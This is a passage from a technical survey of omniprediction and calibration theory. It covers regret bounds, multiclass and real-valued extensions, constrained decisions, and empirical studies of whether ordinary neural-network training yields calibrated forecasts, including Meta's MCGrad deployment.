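Calibrated multiaccuracy again came last. It did worse than the best single forecaster, which has no omniprediction guarantee and was chosen for having the smallest worst-case excess loss on day 14. With 16 thresholds, the game had almost no error after 25 training cases. Gibbs and Tibshirani attribute this to its starting point, an equally weighted combination of the chosen forecasters, which already did well. Merging needed more data to match it.

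This is some evidence against the alternating algorithm, but the comparison has limits. The theory behind that algorithm would set its error tolerance at roughly n^(−1/10) or more, which is 0.4 for 10,000 cases, so the researchers had to choose a much smaller value and skip the data splitting that the proof requires. They also reported each method at a setting they had found to work well. This probably favors the game, because its results were sensitive to its learning rate, whereas merging always did best with its one parameter at zero. They scored only decisions, so the comparison left out any improvement in calibration from the alternating algorithm.

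### When the cases arrive one at a time

A forecaster may have to learn while making decisions, without assuming that future cases resemble past ones. Theorists measure performance here by regret, which is the forecaster's total loss over T rounds minus that of the best rule in hindsight. For a finite class H of rules, Okoroafor and colleagues achieve regret of about √(T·log|H|) for all losses of limited slope at once, which matches the best possible rate for a single loss. If T is 10,000, the √T factor is 100, or 0.01 per round.

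However, no forecaster can serve *all* bounded proper losses in this setting. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* proves that some loss will have a regret of at least T/12, even if the class contains only two rules, one forecasting x and the other x + 0.25. Each outcome is a coin toss. After a 1, every later x is smaller than the current one, and after a 0, every later x is larger. At the end, some threshold θ separates all the 1s from all the 0s, so a user with threshold θ would have lost nothing by following the first rule, and a user with threshold θ + 0.25 would have lost nothing by following the second. The forecaster cannot serve both, because forecasts close to x almost never prompt the second user to act. This doesn't contradict the 1/ε² rate for learning from a fixed dataset, where nobody chooses the next case in response to earlier outcomes.

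The same paper finds faster rates for mixable losses. A loss is mixable if the forecaster can replace any random mixture of forecasts with a single forecast that does at least as well, on a certain exponential scale, whatever the outcome. Squared and logarithmic loss are mixable, as is every proper loss of limited slope, but threshold losses are not. For a finite list of mixable losses, regret need not grow with T. For all mixable losses at once, the best possible rate is about T^(1/3), which is 100 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

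Serving every loss therefore increases regret when the losses are easy. But if squared and logarithmic loss are listed in advance, one algorithm can keep regret constant for both and still achieve T^(1/3) regret for every other mixable loss.

### How large does the model have to be?

One linear score cannot always serve two users with different thresholds, as the earlier example p*(x) = x₁/(x₁ + x₂) showed, but it can serve an important family of convex losses. A single-index model computes a linear score and converts it into a probability with an increasing curve, called a link. Each link has a matching convex loss, whose slope at score t is the link's value at t, minus the outcome y. Logistic loss matches the logistic curve, and squared loss (up to scale) matches a straight line.

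*Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2024) gives an omnipredictor for all matching losses whose links have limited slope. The algorithm, a version of the older Isotron method, alternates between fitting the best increasing curve to the current scores and adjusting the weights by gradient descent. The final predictor keeps the score and curve from each of about 1/ε² rounds, or 400 rounds at ε = 0.05. The algorithm needs about 1/ε⁴ cases, or about 1/ε² if the links are neither too steep nor too flat, and its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the dataset.

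Hu and colleagues asked whether one score would be enough, and in November 2026 *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* proved that it is. Some single-index model does at least as well as the best linear score of limited size under every loss in the family, with no error term. The proof starts from a least-squares fit, whose optimality gives a weaker, one-sided form of calibrated multiaccuracy that is enough for the result.

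The two users in the earlier example compare the predictor with the best linear yes-or-no rule. Under a matching loss, the benchmark is instead the convex loss of a linear score, and a score can have the lowest convex loss in its class while making poor yes-or-no decisions. One score is therefore enough for someone who would otherwise fit a logistic regression, but not for everyone with a threshold. The new learner needs only about 1/ε² cases for smooth versions of these losses, but it searches a finite list of candidates and has no general guarantee of running in polynomial time, so for now a computer can quickly find only the larger model.

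### Every loss in every subgroup

Users may also care about different groups of people. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a predictor of medical emergencies. Intensive-care doctors and actuaries would judge it by different losses, and each might look only at patients of a certain age or with a certain condition. A panpredictor has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class for every loss in every group, and the best rule can differ from one group to the next.

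Training a separate model for each combination would take data in proportion to the number of combinations. The data needed for a panpredictor grows only with the natural logarithm of the number of groups times the number of rules, which is about 14 when there are 1,000 of each. Balakrishnan and colleagues achieve this by extending threshold calibration. They require that, within each group, forecast errors average to nearly zero among the cases where the forecast falls below one cut-off and a given rule's output falls below another, for any choice of the two cut-offs. Their method needs about 1/ε² cases for a randomised panpredictor and 1/ε³ for a deterministic one. Noarov and Roth later reduced the deterministic requirement to about 1/ε².

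The guarantee is weaker for small groups. If a group makes up a share s of the population, the allowed error is ε/√s, so it is five times as large for a group of 4% as for the whole population. A model trained only on that group would have much the same problem, because it would have only 4% of the data.

### Computation and oracles

An algorithm that needs little data can still be slow. The algorithm with which Okoroafor and colleagues reach 1/ε² takes time proportional to the number of rules in the class, which makes it impractical for most classes of interest. For their faster version, they assume an oracle, a procedure that finds the best thresholded rule for any weighting of the data, and they measure speed only by how often the algorithm uses it. Even with the oracle, the bound on data rises to about 1/ε⁴, or 160,000 cases at ε = 0.05. They leave open whether every efficient algorithm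 needs the extra data.

The oracle's task is NP-hard for linear rules, and Gibbs and Tibshirani's methods call the oracle once per threshold. With n = 10,000 and the recommended √n thresholds, that means 100 calls before merging can begin. They could solve these problems exactly in their simulation because it had only one feature and 500 cases.

A learner could fit the rules with a weighted surrogate loss instead. The merging step would still produce a predictor nearly as good at each threshold as the rule supplied for it, but those rules might be far from the best in the class. The M5 experiment avoided this problem because its class had only 43 forecasters, so the best one for a threshold could be found by scoring them all. An organisation that already has a short list of competing models can likewise combine them into an omnipredictor with little computation.

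## Do the guarantees extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes?

Most omniprediction theorems are about outcomes that are either 0 or 1, but operations researchers developed decision-focused learning for quantities such as delivery costs, demand and travel times. Theorists have since extended much of the binary theory to such quantities. How well it carries over depends on how much users need to know about the outcome's distribution and how many actions they choose between.

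### Why one number is not enough

When y is 0 or 1, every user can calculate the expected loss of an action from p alone. With K classes, the expected loss is a sum of K terms, and a forecast needs K − 1 probabilities, since all K add up to 1. A real-valued outcome can take infinitely many values, and no finite list of numbers describes every possible distribution over them.

Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, give the example of a retailer that sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price c that changes daily. This is the newsvendor problem with an unknown price. The best stock level is the one that demand exceeds with probability c, which is the 80% quantile of demand when c is $0.20 and the median when c is $0.50. A forecaster who doesn't know tomorrow's price might need any quantile.

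The binary theory also benefits because every proper loss is a mixture of threshold losses. Gibbs and Tibshirani, citing Kleinberg and colleagues, note that no finite-dimensional family of losses can play the same role with three or more classes. Their method of merging the best rules for each threshold therefore has no direct equivalent there.

### Forecasting a limited set of statistics

A forecaster can still support good decisions under every loss in a family without describing the whole distribution of the outcome y. Gopalan and colleagues consider statistics that are each the average of some function of y, and call a set of them sufficient for the family if they are enough to choose a nearly optimal action under every loss in it. For squared loss, (y − a)² = y² − 2a·y + a², so the averages of y and y² give the expected loss of every action a.

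The newsvendor's loss has a similar form. If a shop orders w units, loses o on each unsold unit and loses b on each missed sale, its loss is

o·(w − y) + (o + b)·max(0, y − w).

Suppose demand is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The average demand is 2, and the average demand in excess of 1, 2 and 3 units is 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1. These four numbers give the expected loss of every order at any prices:

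| Units ordered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsold unit costs $1, missed sale $4 | $8.00 | $4.50 | $2.00 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Unsold unit costs $4, missed sale $1 | $2.00 | $1.50 | $2.00 | $4.50 | $8.00 |

The first shop should order three units and the second should order one, and the same forecast serves both.

Any convex loss on a grid of outcomes is a straight line plus a weighted sum of functions of the form max(0, y − k), one for each point k where the slope changes. With outcomes between 0 and 1 and an allowed error of ε = 0.001, this would take about 1,000 statistics, as many as forecasting the probability of each of 1,000 narrow intervals. Gopalan and colleagues reduce the number to about ε^(−2/3), or 100 (ignoring constants and logarithms), in three steps:

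1. Keep only every tenth function max(0, y − k).
2. Reach each missing one from the nearest one kept, in at most ten steps. Neighbouring functions differ only by a step function, which is zero below some grid point and one grid unit above it.
3. Approximate all 1,000 step functions with combinations of roughly 100 shared functions, each to within a tenth of a grid unit. Ten such errors add up to at most one grid unit, which is 0.001.

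If the slope of the loss stays between −1 and 1, the weights sum to at most 2, so these errors stay small in the final loss. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that about ε^(−2/3) statistics are necessary for convex losses of limited slope, and about 1/ε if the losses need not be convex.

A predictor of these statistics is an omnipredictor if it is calibrated and multiaccurate for suitable tests. The proof again compares real outcomes with simulated ones, but the forecasts for a case may contradict each other. For example, a predictor might forecast a mean of 0.5 and a mean square of 0.2, which no distribution can have because the mean square is never less than the square of the mean. Gopalan and colleagues therefore simulate an outcome by drawing a real one from the cases with the same forecast. Calibration ensures that the statistics of these outcomes are close to the forecast.

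The algorithm is still slow. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of statistics, because calibration requires checking every combination of forecast values, and each new statistic multiplies the number of combinations.

### How the cost grows with the number of classes

The same problem arises with many classes. If a forecaster rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible forecasts for two classes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. With ten classes, estimating the outcome frequencies from 100 cases per forecast would take over 9 million cases.

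*Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives an algorithm for K classes whose loss is within ε of the best linear rule's, for every loss in a family that includes squared loss and cross-entropy. It needs about 1/ε^(K+1) cases, regardless of the number of features. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 cases for three classes and 100 billion for ten. The previous general bound was about 1/ε^(4K+2), or 100 trillion cases for three classes.

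The algorithm builds on David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about repeated games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. It gives conditions under which a player can steer the average payoff into a target set, whatever the opponent does. A forecaster must reach two such targets at once, a low calibration error and a low multiaccuracy error, and being able to reach each alone does not guarantee being able to reach both together. For example, a player who picks a number between 0 and 1 each round can steer the average to 0 or to 1, but not to both.

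Hu and colleagues show that a player can reach several targets at the same time if, for every way of weighting them, some move makes progress on the weighted average. A forecaster always has such a move, by the same minimax argument as in the two-player game for binary outcomes.

They also note that any method that works by achieving both calibration and multiaccuracy needs a number of cases that grows exponentially with K. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* takes a different approach to a narrower family of smooth convex losses. With K classes and d features, min(d, K − 1) linear scores are always enough to match the best linear rule under every loss in the family, and in the worst case that many are necessary. The model must be able to use all the scores together when it computes each class's probability.

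Learning such a model takes about 1/ε² cases for two or three classes and 1/ε^(K−1) for K ≥ 4 classes, which is a billion cases for ten classes and ε = 0.1. The exponent is 2 for any fixed number of classes if the features have a special structure, such as when they only record which of several categories a case belongs to. Whether it can be 2 for four or more classes in general is an open question.

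Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, avoid the exponential growth when the losses and rules come from finite lists. Their forecaster works one case at a time:

1. An online learning algorithm combines the available tests into one that it expects the forecasts to fail.
2. A solver finds a random forecast that will pass this test on average, whatever the outcome turns out to be.
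3. The outcome arrives, and the learning algorithm updates its choice of test.

It needs only the tests for decision OI and hypothesis OI. After T cases, the average excess loss is about √(log(number of losses × number of rules)/T), ignoring constants. With 1,000 losses, 1,000 rules and 10,000 cases, this is about 0.04, whether there are three classes or 100.

A finite list can cover a large family of losses if users have few actions. With ten classes and three actions, a loss is a table of 30 numbers. Rounding each to the nearest hundredth leaves 101³⁰ possible tables. The data requirement depends on the natural logarithm of that number, which is only about 138, so it stays moderate, although no computer could go through the tables one by one.

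### Calibration that depends on the actions

Decision calibration was already based on limiting the number of actions. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out that differences between forecasts matter only if they could lead to different decisions. They consider a company that sells one model of skin disease to many clinics with different treatments and costs. A predictor is decision-calibrated for a family of losses if each clinic can use the forecasts alone to correctly calculate its average loss under its own decision rule and under the rule of any other user in the family.

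A clinic therefore keeps both benefits of a calibrated forecast. It knows its average loss in advance, even if it never learns what happened to some patients, and it cannot lower that loss by switching to a rule designed for someone else's loss.

If the family contains every loss, with any number of actions, decision calibration is the same as full calibration. It is much easier to achieve when the number of actions is bounded. For example, a clinic that chooses between treating and waiting divides the possible forecasts into two regions with a flat boundary. Decision calibration then only requires the forecast errors for each class to average to zero on each side of every such boundary. With two classes, the boundary is a single cut-off and the condition amounts to threshold calibration.

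The amount of data needed to check the condition, or to correct a trained model that fails it, grows only polynomially with the numbers of classes and actions. When Zhao and colleagues corrected neural networks that classified skin lesions and ImageNet photographs, the corrected forecasts led to better decisions and more accurate loss estimates than existing recalibration methods did. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that checking decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general, so computation is a harder problem than data.

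Like full calibration, decision calibration doesn't make a predictor informative, because its guarantee compares a clinic's rule only with other rules that use the same forecasts. The predictor must meet a further condition for the clinic's rule to do about as well as rules that use the patient's features.

### When the mean is all a user needs

Decision calibration extends easily to outcomes that are lists of real numbers, such as the travel times on every road in a city, if each user's loss is linear in those numbers (a weighted sum whose weights depend on the action). As with the SPO loss, a forecast of the conditional means is then enough to choose the best action, even if the numbers are strongly correlated.

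For example, a driver can take road A and then road B, or take road C, which always takes 27 minutes. Road A takes 5 or 15 minutes and road B takes 5 or 25, each with equal probability. The first route takes 25 minutes on average, whether or not the two roads jam on the same days, so a driver who wants the lowest average time should choose it.

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) gives an algorithm that forecasts such lists one case at a time, without assuming that future cases will resemble past ones. For any chosen set of events, it keeps the average error close to zero on the cases where each event occurs. An event might be that a certain user takes a certain action. Farina and Perdomo later reduced the algorithm's running time over T rounds from at least T³ to roughly T.

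Lu, Roth and Shi (2025) use this algorithm for omniprediction in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*. They require the errors to average to zero over the cases where a user takes action a, and also over those where the user takes a while a competing rule recommends b. For linear losses, the first condition implies decision OI and the second implies hypothesis OI, which together give omniprediction.

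Their error bound is proportional to the number of actions, which is acceptable for choosing among five treatments but not for choosing a route. A driver who crosses a ten-by-ten grid of blocks without doubling back has 184,756 routes to choose from. The bound would be too loose to guarantee anything until the forecaster had seen tens of billions of trips.

Farina and Perdomo's work suggests a way round this. As in the SPO loss, let c be the true costs of the roads, ĉ the forecast and w*(ĉ) the route that is cheapest under the forecast. Let r(x) be the route that a competing rule recommends. The extra cost of following the forecast is

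c·w*(ĉ) − c·r(x) = (c − ĉ)·(w*(ĉ) − r(x)) + ĉ·(w*(ĉ) − r(x)).

The last term is never positive, because w*(ĉ) is the cheapest route under ĉ. Following the forecast therefore does at least as well as following the rule if the forecast's errors are uncorrelated with the difference between the two routes. The forecaster can check this once for each competing rule, however many routes there are. Farina and Perdomo prove a bound of this kind for linear losses over any bounded convex set of actions. The same approach could cover a list of delivery companies with different depots if the forecaster added tests for each company. Like training on the SPO loss, it requires knowing the costs of roads that nobody took.

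### Losses that are not linear

A driver who especially dislikes long trips may care about the square of the total time. If roads A and B always jam together, the first route takes 10 or 40 minutes, and the average square is 850. If exactly one of them jams each day, the route takes 30 or 20 minutes, and the average square is 650. The square for road C is 729, so this driver should take road C in the first situation and the first route in the second, although the mean times are the same in both.

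The square of a sum consists of products of pairs, so a forecaster can serve this driver by also forecasting the average product of the times on each pair of roads. In general, Lu and colleagues replace a non-linear loss with a linear one in a longer list of statistics, then apply their method for linear losses. The length of the list varies greatly:

| Loss | Statistics for d outcomes | With d = 10 and error 0.1 |
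|---|---|---|
| Sum of fourth powers of the errors | 4d | 40 |
| Square of a weighted total | d² | 100 |
| Cobb–Douglas (a product of powers, common in economics) | about (1/ε)^(ln d) | about 200 |
| Any loss of limited slope | about (1/ε)^d | 10 billion |

The figures ignore constants. For a single outcome, the last row is only 1/ε, and Lu and colleagues obtain the first sample bound polynomial in 1/ε for losses of limited slope, without requiring convexity. They avoid the exponential growth in Gopalan and colleagues' method because they group cases by the user's action instead of by the full forecast.

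Some losses require a very long or even infinite list of statistics. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if users always take the action with the lowest predicted loss, checking decision calibration with m statistics requires at least about √m cases. If users respond more gradually, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × predicted loss), the number of cases depends only on the error, the number of actions and the sharpness β, not on m.

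If two actions have predicted losses of 0.4 and 0.5 and β is 10, such a user picks the worse action 27% of the time, which adds 0.027 to the predicted loss. A larger β reduces this added loss but makes the response more abrupt, and so harder to check. Few hospitals would want to choose treatments at random, so the result is more useful for modeling how people behave than for telling them how to act.

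### Budgets and fairness requirements

When cases share a budget, a user can no longer choose the action for one case without looking at the others. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni Navon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two people, squared loss and actions that may add up to at most 1. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the best actions are also 0.9 and 0.1. If the second probability is 0.5, the best actions are 0.7 and 0.3, so the first person's action changes even though their probability is still 0.9.

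Hu and colleagues therefore change the post-processing. The user solves the whole constrained problem as if the forecasts were the true probabilities, then applies the solution in the real world. This covers budgets and several fairness requirements, such as giving two groups the same average treatment, or the same average treatment among people who turn out to need it. The learner has to know which groups the constraints refer to, but not which constraints the user will impose.

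The predictor must be accurate within each group. Suppose it forecasts a 0.5 probability that each patient needs surgery, while the true probability is 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in another of the same size. The predictor is calibrated overall. But if a hospital may operate needlessly on at most half of each group, it would conclude from the forecasts that it can operate on everyone, and 80% of the second group would have a needless operation.

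For common losses and constraints, calibration and multiaccuracy within each group are enough. More general convex losses and constraints require multicalibration within each group. A user can then find the best actions efficiently and without further data, because the calculation needs only a few group frequencies, which the learner can store.

These constraints hold only on average and to within a small error, which is enough for an annual budget but not for a bridge with a strict weight limit. The theorems also cover only yes-or-no outcomes and groups that don't overlap, so they don't yet apply to a retailer dividing limited stock among shops with uncertain demand.

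### Where one predictor can replace a decision-specific model

In theory, one predictor can already replace separate models for several kinds of decision, provided that the learner can search the comparison class:

| Decision | What to forecast | Can one predictor replace separate models? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no outcome, any bounded loss | One probability | Yes |
| Yes-or-no outcome with an average budget or fairness requirement | One probability, accurate within each group | Yes, if the groups are known |
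| Several classes, few actions | Class probabilities | Yes for a short list of losses; computation is the obstacle for all losses |
| Linear costs, few options | Mean of each cost | Yes for a short list of losses |
| Linear costs, many routes or plans | Mean of each cost | Perhaps, for a listed set of decisions and competing rules |
| One quantity, such as demand, with changing prices | A limited set of statistics | Yes as far as data is concerned, but computation may be slow |
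| Many quantities, non-linear loss | Anything from a few dozen statistics to billions | Only for special families of losses |

When the decision is known, training on the decision loss is still more practical for the last row and for constraints that must hold in every case. It is also simpler for a company that makes only one kind of decision, because the company gains nothing from a predictor that also works for other losses.

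Two theoretical results would extend the list the most: a fast way to find the worst violation of decision calibration for realistic families of losses when there are many classes, and a version of constrained omniprediction for real-valued outcomes.

Answering this question for routes requires an experiment. A researcher could repeat Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path simulations, but change the tolls and the permitted roads after training. The researcher would retrain one linear model with SPO+ after every change. They would fit another once by least squares, then correct it so that its errors were uncorrelated with the differences between routes. If the corrected model's routes cost about as much as the retrained model's, a delivery company could stop retraining. If they cost clearly more with the same amount of data, retraining would be worth the computing time.

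## Does ordinary training of a large model already close the gap?

Most organisations train one large model on logarithmic loss (log loss) and use its forecasts for every decision, rather than retraining for each decision or running an omniprediction algorithm. Log loss is strictly proper, so a flexible enough model with enough data will approach the true probability p*, which suits every user. But most models are still far from p* when people start to act on their forecasts. Two theoretical results from 2023 suggest that such models can still be safe to use.

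### Why a model that is hard to improve is nearly calibrated

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, asked how far a predictor's squared error could fall if someone simply relabelled its forecasts, for instance by changing every 0.70 to 0.65. They allow only gentle relabellings, in which the change to a forecast v is a function of v with a slope between −1 and 1. They call the largest possible reduction the post-processing gap, although post-processing here means relabelling a forecast and not choosing an action. They prove that

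(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

The left-hand inequality holds for the same reason that the alternating algorithm for calibrated multiaccuracy must stop. If the smooth calibration error is β, some function η of the forecast, with values and slopes between −1 and 1, has a correlation of β with the forecast errors. Adding β·η(p(x)) to every forecast is a gentle relabelling that lowers the squared error by at least β². So if no gentle relabelling lowers the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01, however far the predictor is from p*. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for log loss.

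Logistic regression can stay miscalibrated after training because it cannot relabel its own forecasts. In an example from the same paper, half of all cases have outcome 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have outcome 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The logistic regression with the lowest log loss is roughly 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)). It forecasts 0.7 near x = 0.6, where the true probability is 0.5, and 0.9 near x = 1.5, where the true probability is 1. A user with a threshold of 0.7 acts wrongly on about a tenth of cases, which adds about 0.02 to their average loss. Relabelling the forecasts would help, but training cannot make this correction because the model's score has to be linear in x.

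A neural network can adjust its own forecasts with an extra layer or two. If it has been trained until no such adjustment improves them, it must be nearly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues make this precise for a learner that minimises squared error plus λ times a measure of model complexity. If gentle adjustments each add at most 1 to the complexity, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. They also conjecture that gradient descent finds such improvements without an explicit complexity penalty, but describe this as informal and speculative.

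One limit of the theorem is that it concerns the expected loss on new cases, while training lowers the loss on past ones. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) addresses this limit for training with an L₂ penalty, which discourages large weights.

The other limit matters more for decisions. For the forecaster who announces 0.51 on dry days and 0.49 on rainy ones, a gentle relabelling cannot reverse the order of the two forecasts. The best it can do is change both to 0.5, which lowers the squared error from 0.26 to 0.25. The post-processing gap is therefore only 0.01, yet a user with a threshold of 0.5 is wrong every day. Adding noise to the forecasts limits the user's regret, but the bound is weak. Ignoring constants, a post-processing gap of 0.0001 guarantees a smooth calibration error of at most 0.01, and thus a regret of at most around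 √0.01 = 0.1.

### Large networks and small tests

A stronger result covers forecast errors that depend on the features. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising squared error over networks of n nodes produces a predictor whose errors are nearly uncorrelated with every test that a network of k nodes can compute from the features and the forecast. This holds for all but a limited number of values of n.

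The proof resembles the one for relabelling:

1. Suppose some test has a correlation of γ with the forecast errors. As before, adding γ times the test to the forecast lowers the squared error by at least γ².
2. A network with k + 2 extra nodes can compute the corrected forecast. So if the best n-node network fails a test by γ, the best network with n + k + 2 nodes has a squared error at least γ² lower.
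3. Squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so such a drop can occur at most 1/γ² times in steps of k + 2 nodes. There are k + 2 possible starting points, so at most (k + 2)/γ² sizes can fail.

If training stops within ε of the lowest squared error for that size, the guarantee weakens from γ to √(γ² + ε). Penalizing the number of nodes removes the exceptional sizes, because the learner then adds nodes whenever they lower the loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

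This is the best theoretical case for ordinary training, because it leads to omniprediction. For a user with threshold θ, decision OI only requires the forecast errors to be nearly uncorrelated with whether the forecast exceeds θ, and hypothesis OI only requires them to be nearly uncorrelated with the competing yes-or-no rule. If a small network can compute the rule, small networks can compute both tests almost exactly. A predictor trained on one proper loss then gives the user an average loss at most about 2γ above the rule's, whatever the threshold.

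With k = 100 and γ = 0.05, at most 102/0.0025 = 40,800 sizes can fail. But the allowed excess loss, 2γ, is then 0.1, which is more than the 0.07 a day that the umbrella owner loses by ignoring the forecast and always carrying the umbrella. Reducing the excess to 0.01 requires γ = 0.005, which allows about 4 million sizes to fail. Those could include every size that a small team would use. Błasiok and colleagues also assume unlimited data and computation, and don't address whether gradient descent finds the best network. They warn readers not to conclude that fairness "comes for free" from training neural networks.

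### Image classifiers, then and now

The best-known evidence against the practitioner's view dates from 2017. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on log loss and compared their confidence in the chosen class with their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network was so overconfident that its ECE was 16.5%. A much smaller network of an older design had an ECE of 4.9%.

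Guo and colleagues traced the problem to overfitting. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the log loss on new images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more useful for choosing the most likely class but less useful to anyone who needed its probabilities.

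The remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a single number T before converting them into probabilities, with T chosen to minimise log loss on held-out images. For example, with two classes and T = 2, a forecast of 0.98 becomes about 0.88. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. This fits the theory of Błasiok and colleagues, since the network's loss was hard to reduce on its training images but easy to reduce on new ones. They expected the problem to fade as datasets grew and training loss became a better guide to loss on new cases.

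Newer image models are not always better calibrated than older ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six models on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that the three most recent designs were underconfident instead of overconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older model.

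This weakens the argument that engineers will already have made every easy improvement, since multiplying ConvNeXt's scores by one number was very easy and nobody had done it. This is probably because designers of image models compete on accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot change. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence, but they suggest that regularisation and altered training images may contribute. Some common techniques do change the training target. Label smoothing, for example, replaces a label of 1 with something like 0.9, so the loss is no longer lowest at the true probability.

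Recalibration can also make calibration worse when conditions change. Hekler and colleagues fitted it on clean images and tested the models on blurred, foggy and otherwise corrupted ones. One recent model, EVA, was underconfident on clean images, so temperature scaling raised its confidence. The corrupted images were harder, and the added confidence increased its ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest.

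### Does multicalibration help after training?

A predictor that is calibrated over all cases can still be miscalibrated within groups. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as people over 60 who are married, and measured the calibration error in the worst group. They compared ordinary training with simple recalibration and with two multicalibration algorithms, the original by Hébert-Johnson and co-authors and a newer one based on a two-player game.

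On tabular data, simple neural networks gained almost nothing from multicalibration. In a survey of medical spending (MEPS), the worst-group error was 0.086 after ordinary training and 0.076 after the game-based algorithm, a difference well within the variation between runs. Mortgage application data were an exception, with improvements of 0.03 to 0.07. Multicalibration helped models that were initially badly calibrated, but isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve to the forecasts, often helped nearly as much.

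Multicalibration did better on images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six cases. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision transformer that detects tumours in tissue slides. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032.

These results support ordinary training for small tables of data and a short list of groups. They don't establish that users would make equally good decisions, because Hansen and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy, not losses at different thresholds. On the MEPS data, for example, the original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst-group error of naive Bayes, a simple and badly calibrated classifier, from 0.287 to 0.104 and raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 83.5%. Always answering "no" would be about as accurate, because only about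 17% of outcomes in these data are positive. The neural network was right 86.4% of the time without correction.

A later comparison, *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), found similar but slightly less favourable results for ordinary training. Some uncorrected models already had little multicalibration error, but a correction usually reduced it further.

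### Multicalibration at Meta

The largest deployment points the other way. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a multicalibration method that Meta runs on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions per second. Engineers don't have to list any groups. The method works in rounds:

1. Add the current forecast to the features of each case.
2. Train a set of small decision trees on log loss to correct the forecast. Because the trees can split on both the features and the forecast, they can find groups in which a particular range of forecasts is too high or too low.
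3. Repeat with the corrected forecast, and stop when the log loss on held-out data no longer falls.

In offline tests, Tax and colleagues corrected logistic regressions on 11 public datasets. Their method reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and co-authors. It also reduced log loss by 10%. However, these results are weak evidence about large models. Logistic regression is the textbook case of a model that training cannot calibrate, and the correction adds hundreds of trees, which makes the model much more flexible. The error measure also depends more on the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration than on the size of the miscalibration, so it can be very high for a slightly miscalibrated model on a dataset with millions of records.

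The live results are a better test because the starting models were already flexible. One of Meta's platforms was using 27 models built from decision trees, all with Platt scaling (recalibration with a two-parameter curve). In randomised live comparisons, the multicalibrated version did significantly better for 24 of them. Multicalibration also improved the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, raising it from 0.53 to 0.66 for one model. Recalibration that preserves the order of predictions can't change this area, so the original models must have missed real patterns in the features.

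On a second platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated 120 models with and without the method, then 65 models in a later period. Log loss improved for 89% of the first group and 80% of the second.

| Change in the first group of 120 models | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Best tenth, at least | −26.5% | −93.9% |
| Median model | −1.4% | −53.8% |
| Worst tenth, at least | +0.02% | +7.6% |

For the median model, the correction halved the calibration error but barely changed the log loss. Log loss is a weighted average of threshold losses, so users of a typical model probably gained little on average, though some at particular thresholds may have gained much more. For the tenth of models that improved most, ordinary training had clearly left a large gap. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and blamed most of the failures on engineers' mistakes, such as training and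 testing on different populations.

The original models may have been undertrained. Meta's method also minimises log loss, and Tax and colleagues don't report whether giving the original models the same extra trees would have worked equally well. If it would have, the practitioner's principle would still hold, but ordinary training would have fallen short in practice on most of the models they tested.

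### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

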